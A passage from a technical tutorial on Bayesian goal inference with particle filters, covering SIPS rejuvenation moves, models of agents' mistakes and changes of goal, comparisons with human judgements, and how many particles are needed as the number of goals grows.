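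Recording the planner's choices also saves the observer from adding up the probabilities of all the searches that could return the same plan. If the particle stores the budget and random choices of one search, the observer only has to multiply the probabilities of those choices.

In Gen, the user is still responsible for writing a valid move. A move that alters the observations, for example, does not preserve the posterior. Gen has optional checks that catch this mistake and test whether an involution is its own inverse. It makes sense to turn them on while developing a new move and off afterwards for speed.

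### Changing the weight instead of rejecting the move

A rejected move leaves the particle unchanged, so the observer has spent computation on a simulation and gained nothing. GenParticleFilters.jl also offers move-reweight rejuvenation, in which the observer always takes the new hypothesis and multiplies the particle's weight by

π(x′) · L(x | x′) / (π(x) · K(x′ | x))

K is the distribution that proposes the change, and L is a backward distribution over ways to undo it. If L is the same proposal run in reverse, this is the Metropolis-Hastings ratio. In the example, a blue particle that switches to a perfectly matching red history has its weight multiplied by 5.4. If the red history never matches, the multiplier is 0.007, and the observer has replaced a mediocre blue hypothesis with a nearly worthless red one. Metropolis-Hastings would almost certainly have kept the blue particle.

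The choice of L determines how much the weights vary. GenParticleFilters.jl recommends that L approximate the probability of each earlier hypothesis given the particle's current one. If L matches this probability exactly, the weight multiplier depends only on the new hypothesis.

*SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos et al., 2023) extends this idea to proposals that are themselves complicated programs. The user writes one program that proposes a change and another that proposes how to undo it, and the software computes the weight. For goal inference, the forward program could simulate several red histories, compare them with the agent's path and keep the best one. The backward program would then have to account for the discarded histories. Choosing among several histories would address the main weakness of the SIPS goal move, which commits to the first history it simulates.

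Lew and colleagues report better results with less computation in 3D object tracking, state-space modelling and data clustering. The gains may not carry over to SIPS because, unlike these applications, it runs a planner inside each particle, so every extra simulation takes a lot of computation. However, Zhi-Xuan is one of the paper's authors, and goal inference is part of the motivation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *SMCP3* (2023), a short note about the work, argues that an AI assistant should be cautious or ask a question when it is unsure what a person wants. To do this, the assistant needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty, and if it has lost the right goal through resampling, it has no reason to ask about that goal.

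### When to make the moves

SIPS tries rejuvenation only after it resamples, and it resamples only when the effective sample size is low. This trigger fails when every particle is wrong. After the agent's left turn, all six particles in the example have mispredicted the move and have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 6 and the observer neither resamples nor rejuvenates. The result is more misleading with the noise SIPS actually uses. The yellow particles end up one square diagonally from the agent and the blue ones two squares away in a straight line, so yellow gets almost all the weight. The effective sample size is then 3, still above the threshold of 1.5, and the observer is nearly certain of yellow although no particle predicted the turn.

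The problem does show up in the average likelihood before normalising, so an observer who also starts a round of moves when this average is unusually low would look for a new explanation at the right time.

The observer should decide whether to rejuvenate the whole set of particles. Rejuvenating only the particles that mispredicted the agent's last action saves computation, but it breaks the detailed balance that the Metropolis-Hastings rule relies on. A repaired particle would no longer qualify for rejuvenation, so particles could switch to matching histories but never back, and the observer would become overconfident in those histories. An observer who selects particles this way must include the selection in the acceptance ratio.

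Rejuvenation moves can also follow a fixed schedule. The newer grid-world script on GitHub turns resampling off and makes replanning moves every second step. Without resampling, no goal can disappear, so the script doesn't need a goal move. But a Metropolis-Hastings move leaves a particle's weight unchanged, so a red particle with a repaired plan still has the low weight that resulted from its old one. Its share of the total weight can grow only if it predicts later moves better than the other particles do. Replanning every second step therefore makes sense, since it can correct a particle before it has lost much weight.

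The observer can also limit how far back the moves reach. An example for GenParticleFilters.jl, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, then changes only the choices from the two most recent time steps. The computation per move therefore stays constant as the history grows. These moves suit tracking an object that starts and stops moving, but they can't restore a lost goal, because the goal is chosen at the first step.

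In its main loop, the SIPS pseudocode calls rejuvenation before extending the particles to the newest step, but passes the rejuvenation step the newest observation and a state that the filter hasn't simulated yet. If the observer used that observation in the acceptance ratio and again in the next weight update, the observation would count twice. Updating the weights and resampling before extending any plans, the order that saves searches, also avoids this double counting if rejuvenation comes right after resampling. A restored goal then appears in the estimate immediately if the observer reports the probabilities again after the moves.

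### Cost and tuning

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found rejuvenation hard to tune, and the extra planning it required slowed the filter down. They needed it for the detour and the failed attempt in the gem maze, and more generally for agents that make serious mistakes. For those demonstrations they used 30 particles per goal, three times as many as in the accuracy tests, and chose the goal move with probability 0.25 and the replanning move otherwise.

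With three gems, that means 90 particles and about 22 goal moves in each round. The earlier figure of 2,100 states for 30 particles is 70 states per particle for a whole path. A goal move late in the path has to simulate nearly all of it again, so 22 of them would examine roughly 1,500 states. The main loop for 90 particles would examine about 6,300 over the whole problem. Four late rounds would therefore require about as much planning as the main loop, without counting the replanning moves.

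Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left rejuvenation out of their accuracy and speed tables after finding that SIPS did well without it when the observer's model matched the agent. This makes the published evidence harder to interpret. The 0.70 seconds per step in the gem maze excludes rejuvenation, while the demonstrations of SIPS following an agent through a serious mistake depend on it. No comparison on the same set of paths shows how much accuracy or computation the moves add. One reviewer asked for these trade-offs to be discussed in the main paper, but most of the discussion is still in the supplement.

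Users therefore have to tune the moves themselves, and the acceptance rate is the most useful measurement to record. Gen returns a true-or-false value for whether each attempt was accepted. The rates for goal moves and replanning moves should be recorded separately because they indicate different problems. If the observer proposes the right goal but nearly always rejects it, the simulated histories don't fit the observations, and a higher goal-move probability will mostly waste computation. Better heuristics, more attempts per goal or somewhat more observation noise are more likely to help. If the observer rarely proposes the right goal, the softmax is probably too sharp, and dividing the distances by a larger number spreads the proposals more evenly.

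Rejuvenation moves can have a high acceptance rate without adding variety, because replanning from the last step often returns the same plan, which the observer then accepts. Counting the distinct goals and next actions before and after a round shows whether the moves added variety.

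## Handling mistakes, failed plans and changes of mind

A rejuvenation move can give a particle a new history only if the agent model could have produced it, so the observer can explain only the mistakes that the model allows. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand and set off for her next goal.

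### Four explanations for one detour

Suppose an agent in the gem maze walks six steps towards the yellow gem, then turns round and goes to the blue one. A detour like this can have at least four causes, and each belongs in a different part of the agent model.

- **A slip.** The agent has a good plan but carries out the wrong action. The model replaces the planned action with a random one, with a small probability at each step.
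- **A short-sighted plan.** The agent does what it planned, but its search stopped before it found the flaw. SIPS models this with a limited search budget and a heuristic that overlooks some obstacles.
- **A confused goal.** The agent has a distorted version of its goal in mind for a while, such as a misspelt word. The model keeps the intended goal fixed and adds a current goal, which can depart from the intended one and return to it.
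- **A change of goal.** The agent wanted the yellow gem and now wants the blue one. The model includes a probability, at each step, that the agent takes up a new goal and keeps it.

SIPS needs no extra mechanism for intermediate tasks that serve the final goal, because its planner fetches keys as part of getting the gem. Baker and colleagues, whose agents had no such planner, modelled these tasks as unmarked subgoals on the way to the final goal.

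The choice between these explanations has a huge effect on the probabilities. If an agent slips 5 per cent of the time, independently at each step, the probability of six slips in a row is at most

0.05⁶ = 0.000000016

or 1.6 in 100 million. The true figure is lower, because each slip also has to go in the right direction. With three wrong moves to choose from at each step, it is about two in 100 billion. By contrast, if one search in ten produces the whole detour, as in the earlier comparison of the two SIPS agents, and the agent makes no slips, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.07.

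A change of goal lies in between. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 2 per cent chance of drawing a new goal at random from the three gems. The probability that an agent starting out wanting yellow switches to blue at exactly the right step, without any slips or other changes, is then about 0.005. The short-sighted plan is the better explanation, but only if the search would produce it. If the six steps lead away from the blue gem through open floor, hardly any SIPS search for blue will produce them, and the change of goal becomes far more likely. The observer can therefore use the layout of the maze to help tell the explanations apart.

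The length of a detour also helps identify the kind of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares someone who takes one step out of the house before going back for their keys with someone who gets as far as the bus stop. The single step could easily be a slip, but the walk to the bus stop looks like a failure to plan.

### An agent that turns back

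In the first gem maze, the agent that wants the blue gem opens a door with its only key, then turns back for a second key at about step 17. A SIPS particle whose goal is the blue gem can reproduce this if one of its searches happens to be short. Fetching the second key brings the agent no closer to the gem, so a short search returns a path through the first door. When that plan runs out, a new search finds the second door and returns a plan that goes back for the key.

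The yellow particles have plans that continue towards the yellow gem. After the agent's first step back, each of these particles is two squares away from the agent, and its weight falls by a factor of about 80 trillion under the SIPS noise settings. If a blue particle has turned back at the same moment, the observer switches to blue almost at once. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues relied on rejuvenation in these demonstrations to supply blue particles that turn back.

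The Boltzmann baseline reacts slowly because it treats each step back as a fairly ordinary random action. Suppose the yellow gem is five steps ahead, the blue gem is 20 steps away by way of the key, and the agent can only move forward or back. With the baseline's discount of 0.9 and α = 5, the first step back has a probability of 0.35 if the goal is the yellow gem and 0.53 if it is the blue one. An observer who considers yellow ten times as likely as blue needs to see seven such steps before judging blue more likely.

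The plan-cost model also recovers slowly because the detour lengthens every route to the blue gem. In a second maze, it ranked the red gem above the blue one between steps 17 and 20.

### An agent that wastes its only key

In the failed attempt described earlier, the agent turns towards the first of the doors guarding the blue gem at step 19, and uses its only key on it at step 21. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal at step 19, before the mistake becomes irreversible, and its estimate stays stable afterwards. Because the heuristic ignores locked doors, a short search for the blue gem is likely to lead to the far side of the first door.

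The Boltzmann baseline gives the red gem the highest probability throughout, and its probabilities stop changing after step 21 because no gem is within reach. The plan-cost model returns to a probability of one third for each gem, although it had already ruled out the red one. In a second failed attempt, the yellow gem is still within reach after the mistake, and the plan-cost model treats it as the only possible goal.

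An assistant using the plan-cost model would then help the agent get the yellow gem. SIPS can still infer that the agent wanted the blue one. This inference would be more useful slightly earlier, while the agent still has its key. SIPS put most of its probability on blue before the agent used the key in both failed attempts, but these are two hand-picked examples.

### A pilot comparison with people

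Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people to infer the goals. Participants watched ten trajectories through gem mazes. Four were efficient, and six included a marked detour or failure. At the first step, every sixth step and the last step, participants chose the most likely gem and used sliders to rate how likely the others were compared with it.

Across all ten trajectories, average human ratings correlated at 0.89 with the SIPS probabilities and at 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann baseline. For the agent that went back for its second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. The baseline had an unusual advantage because it planned on states taken from the same trajectories it was then tested on.

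The study was small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report 8 participants in the main text but 5 in the supplement. They also did not report a correlation for the plan-cost model, which had been more accurate than SIPS in many of their other tests. A correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If SIPS's probabilities always moved twice as far from one third as people's do, the correlation would be perfect even though SIPS was much too confident.

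The gap between 0.89 and 0.51 is large, but some of it may come from the baseline's preference for nearby goals, which has little to do with mistakes. A fairer comparison would use a Boltzmann agent without discounting.

### Adding slips and confused goals

Alanqary and colleagues made that comparison, with more participants and a richer model of mistakes. Two probabilities extend the SIPS agent:

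Current goal: gₜ ~ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)

Action: aₜ = the planned action with probability 1 − ε, otherwise a random other action

g₀ is the intended goal, which the observer wants to infer, and gₜ is the goal the agent has in mind at time t. At each step, an agent with the correct goal confuses it with probability ε_g, and a confused agent corrects itself with the same probability. In Block Words, a confused goal has its letters in a random order, so an agent that wants to spell "pear" may try to build "paer". The gem maze has no confused goals, because its goals are too simple to mix up.

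The observer runs SIPS on this extended agent with 100 particles per goal and averages the results of ten runs. Using many particles helps because a particle can explain a slip only by making the same one at the same time. With ε = 0.05 and three wrong moves available, about one particle in 60 does so. Any particular confused goal is also rare. The letters of "pear" have 23 wrong orders, so if half of the 100 particles for "pear" were confused, only about two would have "paer" as their goal.

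Alanqary and colleagues designed 16 trajectories for each setting. In the gem maze, the agent moved efficiently, took a few false steps, had to go back for a key, or ended up with the gem locked out of reach. In Block Words, it worked efficiently, misspelled the word, buried a block it needed later, or made a slip such as picking up the neighbouring block. Each time the animation paused, participants marked the goal or goals they thought most likely, and they earned more if they gave the true goal a high probability. After excluding people who failed the comprehension checks or scored too few points, the researchers analysed 18 participants for the gem maze and 27 for Block Words.

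The full model's correlation with the average human judgement was 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than for any simpler model. In one maze, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. When that door opened at step 8, both people and the full model inferred that red was the goal. The Boltzmann model instead shifted probability towards yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach. This Boltzmann model used a fixed penalty per step and no discounting, so a preference for nearby goals can't fully explain the earlier failures.

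Similarly, in the misspelling example, both people and the full model favoured "pear" when the agent had stacked "paer" at step 7, and still did when the agent corrected the tower at step 15. The Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to build from "paer".

### Where simpler models did as well or better

The full model did not match people best in every category. When the agent in the gem maze only slipped, the Boltzmann model and a version of the full model without short-sighted planning both matched people slightly better. In Block Words, other models did slightly better on trajectories with planning mistakes and on those with slips. The Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on the planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest this is because the mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, so random action noise could explain them.

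This fits the calculation for the six-step detour. Modeling short-sighted plans has a large advantage when one bad decision leads to many wrong actions, but little or none when it leads to only one wrong action. In Block Words, the version without slips matched people worst overall, so slips are the better first choice there for a user who can add only one kind of mistake. Modeling short-sighted plans matters more in a maze with long corridors and single-use keys.

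When a model leaves out one kind of mistake, fitting it to people's judgements can increase another kind to compensate. In Block Words, the full model had a slip probability of 0.05. Removing confused goals raised the best-fitting slip probability to 0.20 and the search noise γ from 0.02 to 0.50. Removing short-sighted plans also raised the slip probability to 0.20. In the gem maze, the best-fitting Boltzmann agent had α = 0.125, which makes a step towards the goal only about 1.3 times as likely as a step away from it. Matching people's judgements about an agent that plans badly therefore required modelling it as one that moves almost at random.

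Alanqary and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest correlation and then reported that correlation, which favours models with more settings to adjust. To check for this, they compared the models across all the settings they had tried, and the full model usually still did better. In a workshop version, they fitted the settings to each trajectory separately and obtained correlations of 0.88 and 0.89. Using the same settings for all 16 trajectories lowered these figures only slightly, so the good fit does not depend on adjusting the model to each trajectory.

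### When the agent really changes its goal

A confused agent still has its original goal, g₀, so the observer should keep inferring it. With the fitted ε_g of 0.2, a confusion lasts five steps on average. An agent that has changed its mind does not return to g₀, so an observer who keeps inferring g₀ will be wrong from then on. The two can look alike at first. "Reap" has the same letters as "pear", so an agent that stacks "reap" may have misspelt "pear" or may have decided on a different word. The observer can only find out by waiting to see whether the agent corrects the tower.

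To follow a lasting change, the filter needs a goal transition probability. In a simple version, the agent draws a new goal from the prior with probability ρ at each step. Before using the next observation, the observer updates each goal's probability to

P⁻(g) = (1 − ρ) · P(g) + ρ · P₀(g)

where P₀ is the prior. The observer then applies Bayes' rule as usual. This update moves every goal a little way back towards its prior probability, so older evidence gradually loses its influence.

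Allowing for changes of mind slows convergence when the agent has not changed its mind. Suppose there are three equally likely goals and each step is 1.5 times as likely under the true goal as under either of the others. The last column of the table assumes the agent switches to another goal after 20 steps.

| Switching probability ρ | Steps until the true goal reaches 0.95 | Highest probability it can reach | Steps until the new goal takes the lead |
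|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 11 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 0.1 | never | 0.87 | 5 |

A switching probability of 0.02 makes the observer two steps slower at the start but twelve steps faster after a change. At 0.1 the observer reacts even faster, but its confidence never exceeds 87 per cent, so an assistant that acts only above 90 per cent would never act.

People seem to allow for changes of goal. Baker and colleagues compared a fixed-goal model, a changing-goal model, a subgoal model and a simple rule based only on the latest movement. In their experiment with online judgements, the changing-goal model matched people best, at a switching probability of 0.25 per action. People probably gave recent movements more weight than older ones, rather than expecting the agent to change its goal about every four steps, as that probability literally implies.

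### Putting goal changes into the particles

SIPS needs two modifications before its particles can change goals. Each particle must redraw its goal at every step and discard its plan when the goal changes. If it kept the plan, a particle that switched from yellow to blue would continue towards the yellow gem until the plan ran out.

Goal transitions can restore a goal that no particle holds any more without simulating the agent's whole history, since a particle that has followed the agent so far continues from its current state. But the particle has to switch goals at the right step. Suppose all 30 particles follow an agent to a junction with yellow as their goal, but the agent then switches to blue and turns round. With ρ = 0.02, each particle has a probability of 0.0067 of switching to blue at that step, so there is an 82 per cent chance that none does. A particle that switches one step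 later is already on the wrong square. The observer can propose more goal changes after a surprising observation and correct the weights accordingly, or use a replanning move that also redraws the goal from the turning point onwards.

*Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) describes a filter that has no transition probability. Each particle keeps its goal and intended arrival time until it is discarded. When the filter resamples, it copies the stronger particles and gives the discarded ones random new goals and positions, so new hypotheses enter only at resampling. As in SIPS, a resampling trigger based on effective sample size would not fire when all the particles are equally wrong.

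People often don't choose new goals at random. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, the next set of candidate goals depends on the current situation and on which goals are already complete. A person who has just opened the oven may well want to put food in it. In a filter with a fixed list of goals, the observer can model this by making some transitions between goals more likely than others.

### How much does a switching model help?

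In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) tested goal changes in simulation. A target moved across an 81 by 61 grid with obstacles and 45 possible destinations, and picked a new destination every 30 to 100 steps. Its movement followed a Boltzmann model whose noise level changed whenever the destination did. They compared four observers on 500 trajectories. "Prediction accuracy" is how often the observer's most likely region contained the target's future position, averaged over the next 20 steps.

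| Observer | Average probability of the true goal | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed noise level | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Fixed goal, learned noise level | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed noise level | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, learned noise level | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Allowing the goal to switch nearly doubled the probability the observer assigned to the true goal. Learning the noise level helped a little when the observer also allowed for switching, and not at all otherwise. An observer that assumes a fixed goal can only explain a change of direction as noise, so it infers that the target is moving erratically when it is heading efficiently for somewhere else. In one example with three successive destinations, the fixed-goal observers ended up favouring a destination in the opposite direction from the target's movement.

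The full method took only slightly longer than the simplest observer, at 1.67 milliseconds per step compared with 1.39, partly because it calculates the goal probabilities directly, without particles. But the test favoured switching models, since the simulated target regularly changed its destination. Yin and colleagues did not report how much accuracy the switching model loses on targets that never change destination. Their target also had no partial plans, so the results provide little evidence about how well an observer could tell a change of goal from a short-sighted plan.

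### Mistaken beliefs

An agent can also take a detour because it is wrong about the world. It may walk to a door it believes is open, find it locked, and turn back. The SIPS agent always knows the true state, but with a heuristic that ignores walls, it can act as if it believed there were none. It stops acting like a person with that false belief when it plans again, because a longer search will reveal the wall from any distance, while the person has to go and see it.

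Representing beliefs explicitly makes each particle more complicated, because it has to contain the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) takes this approach. In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Pöppel and Kopp (2018) instead propose an observer that uses a simple model with a definite assumption about the agent's beliefs, and switches to another assumption when the agent's behaviour becomes too surprising. On data from people navigating under different kinds of uncertainty, this switching model gave better inferences than a full model of beliefs and was more efficient.

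A particle filter already computes a measure of surprise, the average likelihood before normalising. When this average falls sharply, an observer could try particles in which the agent has a different belief, such as "this door is open". But a slip or a change of goal would also lower the average, so a low value alone doesn't show that the observer had the agent's belief wrong.

### Can behaviour reveal the goal at all?

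Each extra kind of mistake an observer allows for adds another way to explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the extreme case of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). An agent's behaviour results from both its preferences and its way of planning, and they argue that an observer who knows nothing about either can't separate the two by watching the agent's behaviour.

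An agent that goes straight to the blue gem may want the gem and plan well, or it may want to avoid the gem and plan so badly that it always chooses the worst possible action. The two agents behave identically in every maze, so more observations don't help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, because absurd combinations like the second can be about as simple as the sensible one. The observer needs assumptions about the agent that do not come from its behaviour.

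The usual reply is that goal inference makes such assumptions from the start. Baker and colleagues called the problem ill-posed in 2009 and said that solving it requires strong prior knowledge about what agents' mental states are like. SIPS assumes a short list of goals, a planner that searches towards its goal, and a heuristic that favours getting closer to it. The model assigns almost no probability to an agent that reliably moves away from its goal. Under these assumptions, different goals lead to different behaviour, so the observer can tell them apart.

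Under this reply, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still holds, and the conclusions depend on the assumptions. That is reasonable in a maze, where few people would doubt that an agent walking towards a gem wants it. It is less reassuring when the observer wants to learn what a person values in general, because people may disagree about whether a choice reflects a mistake or an unusual preference.

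The fitted slip probabilities in Block Words show that a milder version of the problem remains even when the assumptions hold. But an observer who only wants the goal does not need to choose between explanations and can add up their probabilities instead. People may do something similar. Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two trajectories they saw. When the agent had made one, 81 per cent noticed in the gem maze and 70 per cent in Block Words, but participants correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time.

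## Choosing how many particles to use as the number of goals grows

If the number of particles is fixed, adding goals leaves fewer particles per goal, and allowing for more kinds of mistakes gives the particles more ways to differ. A filter that works well when the goal is one of three gems can fail when the goal is one of 500 words, because no particle has the right word.

### Does any particle have the right goal?

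Write G for the number of goals and k for the number of particles (N in the earlier formulas). If the observer draws each particle's goal at random and all goals are equally likely, the probability that no particle has the true goal is

P(miss) = (1 − 1/G)ᵏ

If starting goals are drawn independently and uniformly, the chance that no particle starts with the true goal is about 37 per cent when there are as many particles as goals, unless there are very few goals. With ten times as many particles as goals, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. With 50 particles and 500 goals, it is about 90 per cent, so the filter has usually failed before the agent moves.

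To keep the probability of a miss below δ, the observer needs about G · ln(1/δ) particles, or about 4.6 per goal when δ is 1 per cent. Covering every goal takes more particles. With 20 goals, the observer needs about 150 for a 99 per cent chance that every goal has at least one. This standard makes sense online because the agent's later actions may favour a goal that looks unlikely now.

When the prior is unequal, random draws are more likely to leave the unlikely goals without a particle. A goal with a prior of 0.01 gets no particle in 61 per cent of runs with 50 particles. Dividing the particles evenly among the goals removes this risk if the number of particles, k, is at least the number of goals, G. Otherwise, some goals must go without a particle.

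### Does that particle also have a plan that fits?

A particle with the right goal is of little use if its plan leads somewhere the agent didn't go. Let f be the probability that a particle with the true goal has a plan close enough to the agent's path to keep its weight. With m particles for that goal, the probability that none has such a plan is (1 − f)ᵐ. The table uses three values of f. The second is for the open room with 35 equally short routes, and the third is for an agent that makes one particular slip, which about one particle in 60 reproduces.

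| Chance that a plan fits | 10 particles per goal | 30 per goal | 100 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11% fail | 0.1% fail | almost never |
| 1 in 35 | 75% fail | 42% fail | 6% fail |
| 1 in 60 | 85% fail | 60% fail | 19% fail |

Covering the plans therefore often takes more particles than covering the goals. To keep the risk of failure below 5 per cent, the observer needs 14 particles per goal when one plan in five fits, but 104 per goal in the open room. With three gems in that room, the observer needs 312 particles, although three would be enough to cover the goals.

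### A general estimate of the sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derived a more general rule. They showed that under fairly broad conditions importance sampling needs about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the target. For a posterior P and a proposal Q over hypotheses x, it is

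D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose the proposal is a uniform prior over G goals and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them. Only one term of the sum remains, and it equals ln(1 / (1/G)) = ln G, so the required sample size is about exp(ln G) = G. If only a fraction f of the plans for that goal fit the observations, the required sample size becomes about G / f, which combines the two requirements above.

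A better proposal reduces the number of samples needed. If the observer uses the first few blocks in a tower to guess the word, and the guess gives the true word a probability of 0.2, the number falls from 500 with the uniform prior to 5. But if the proposal gives the true word a probability of only 0.0001, the observer needs about 10,000 samples.

A large number of possible plans does not by itself require many samples. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the target is a uniform distribution over the shortest paths between opposite corners of a square grid. The sampler flips a coin to move up or right until it hits an edge. A 10-by-10 grid has 184,756 such paths, but exp(D) is only about 1.6 because the coin flips produce nearly the right distribution. Many samples are needed when the observations single out a few paths that the sampler rarely produces.

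The full theorems are more precise than this rule, as *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out. With exp(D + t) samples, the expected error of an estimated probability is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(ln(P/Q) > D + t/2)

where the probability under the root is that of a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. The second term shows when the rule is unreliable, which is when ln(P/Q) varies widely among the hypotheses the posterior considers likely. Even without that term the bound is loose. For a posterior on a single goal and ten particles per goal, it allows an error of 0.56, while the true goal is missing in only about 1 run in 22,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis made no attempt to find the tightest bounds, so exp(D) is best treated as an order of magnitude.

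They also gave a version for rare events, where the estimate has to be accurate relative to a small true value. For example, a security system may need to distinguish a 2 per cent probability of data theft from a 0.2 per cent one. D is then the divergence from the proposal to the posterior restricted to data theft, and the number of particles required is again about G / f. An unlikely goal therefore needs about as many particles as a likely one whose plans are equally hard to match.

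### When the particles look healthy but the goal is missing

Suppose that one of 500 words has a posterior probability of just over one half and the other 499 share the rest equally. Then exp(D) is about 11, but a filter with 11 particles drawn from a uniform prior includes the leading word only 2 per cent of the time. With 50 particles, it misses the word in nine runs out of ten. In those runs, all the particles have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 50, the maximum. In the other runs, the filter finds the word but gives it a probability of at least 0.91, when the correct value is just over one half.

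*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses a more cautious measure, ρ = Σ P(x)² / Q(x), and shows that a sample much larger than ρ is sufficient. For the 500 words, ρ is about 126. When the posterior is on a single goal, ρ equals G, as exp(D) does. The effective sample size is roughly k / ρ, but only if the particles include the hypotheses that matter. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes another version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

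ESS_KL = k / exp(Σ w̃ᵢ · ln(k · w̃ᵢ))

For the six-particle filter after its second move, this gives 2.6 instead of 2.29. In the 500-word example it would also give 50, because it too depends only on the weights the filter already has.

Chatterjee and Diaconis used a case with the same structure to show the limits of their diagnostic, the largest normalised weight averaged over many independent runs. With fewer than 100 particles, this average can't get down to their suggested threshold of about 0.01, even if all the weights are equal. Averaging over runs is still a good idea here, because the one run in ten that finds the missing word gives a very different answer from the others.

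### What resampling changes

These theorems apply to independent samples, and resampling can reduce the number of particles an observer needs when the samples are plans. Suppose the agent's route has four stages, and a search for the right goal picks the same direction as the agent 30 per cent of the time at each stage. A particle with the right goal then matches the whole route with probability 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 123. Ten such particles, if independent, have an 8 per cent chance of including a complete match.

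Now suppose the observer resamples within the goal after each stage, keeping ten particles for it. Copies of a particle that matched the first stage search separately at the second, so the filter needs only one match in ten at each stage. The probability of following the whole route rises to

(1 − 0.7¹⁰)⁴ = 0.89

SIPS draws plans a piece at a time but draws each goal only once, so resampling can't reduce the number of particles needed to cover the goals. An ordinary filter resamples across all the goals, so the true goal gains particles while the observed actions favor it and loses them while they favor other goals. An observer who expects misleading early actions should therefore start with more particles than the single-stage calculation gives.

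### Budgets and running times in published tests

In their accuracy tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used 10 particles per goal, or 200 for Intrusion Detection. They used 30 per goal for the detours and failed attempts. Alanqary and colleagues, who also modelled slips and confused goals, used 100 per goal and averaged ten runs, so each of their Block Words estimates came from 5,000 particles.

The particle budgets rise with the variety of mistakes, as the calculation for plans suggests. However, the 2020 paper doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of particles, so it is hard to tell whether 10 per goal was more than needed or barely enough. It was certainly enough to cover the goals, since with 200 random draws over 20 goals, the true goal is missing at the start about once in 28,000 runs. The errors in Intrusion Detection, about one case in eight, must therefore have come mostly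 from plans that didn't fit or from goals lost later.

The next table compares running times in seconds. The last column is for the plan-cost model, which is adapted from plan recognition as planning. Its entries are ranges because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed this model separately on optimal and suboptimal paths.

| Test | Goals | SIPS, start-up | SIPS, each further step | SIPS, average per step | Plan-cost model, average per step |
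|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem maze | 3 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 3.1–3.2 |
| Block Words | 5 | 20.8 | 2.46 | 4.15 | 26–39 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 375 | 6.60 | 28.0 | 330–374 |

On the task with 20 goals, SIPS was about twelve times as fast as the plan-cost model on the same machine. The plan-cost model replans for every goal at every step, and those plans get longer as the agent moves away from most of the goals. But the plan-cost model ranked the true goal first in every Intrusion Detection case from the first quarter of the path onwards, so SIPS was faster but somewhat less accurate.

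The average of 28.0 seconds includes a startup time of more than six minutes, after which SIPS took 6.6 seconds for each further step. The initial delay may be acceptable if the observer can prepare before the agent begins, but probably not if the observer has to respond to an unexpected situation.

These figures don't show how runtime scales with the number of goals alone. Average time per step rises nearly sevenfold from Block Words, with 5 goals, to Intrusion Detection, with 20, but the number of states also rises from 100,000 to about 10³⁰. The effect of the domain is clearer in the plan-cost model, whose time per goal would stay constant if only the number of goals changed. On optimal paths, that time rises from 1.1 seconds in the gem maze to 5.3 in Block Words and 18.7 in Intrusion Detection.

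The number of states SIPS searches per particle depends much less on the domain. It examined about 70 in the gem maze, 50 in Block Words and 67 in Intrusion Detection. Planning time in a given domain should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of particles.

### When listing every goal is better

If the plan is deterministic given the goal, as in the group's later agent model, every particle with the same goal has the same plan, so extra copies add nothing. An observer who sees the agent's states and actions exactly can keep one particle per goal, start it with the goal's prior as its weight, and multiply that weight by the probability of each action. The normalized weights are then the exact posterior.

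With one particle per goal, inference takes at most G · B · T search iterations, where G is the number of goals, B the search budget and T the number of time steps. For 500 goals, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, that is a million iterations. A filter with ten separately computed particles per goal would do ten times as much work and give a less accurate answer. With a deterministic planner, sampling saves time only if the observer uses fewer particles than there are goals.

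Other unknown quantities can multiply the number of combinations without multiplying the number of searches. With 500 goals and the 33 values of β used earlier, there are 16,500 combinations. But β doesn't affect the estimated costs, so the observer can run 500 searches per step and use each result for all 33 values. An unknown search budget takes more computation because different budgets can lead to different cost estimates.

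Exact enumeration becomes too slow as the number of goals grows. In the open-ended version of Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed between 145 and 807 words, depending on the starting blocks. On a laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action with a breadth-first search that updated the plan every second step. It took 38 seconds with A* search at every step. With the faster search, filters of 2 to 50 particles took less than a second.

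### How the number of goals can grow exponentially

Enumerating all G goals takes computation linear in G, but G can grow exponentially with the number of subgoals. If a goal is any combination of n optional subgoals, G is 2ⁿ.

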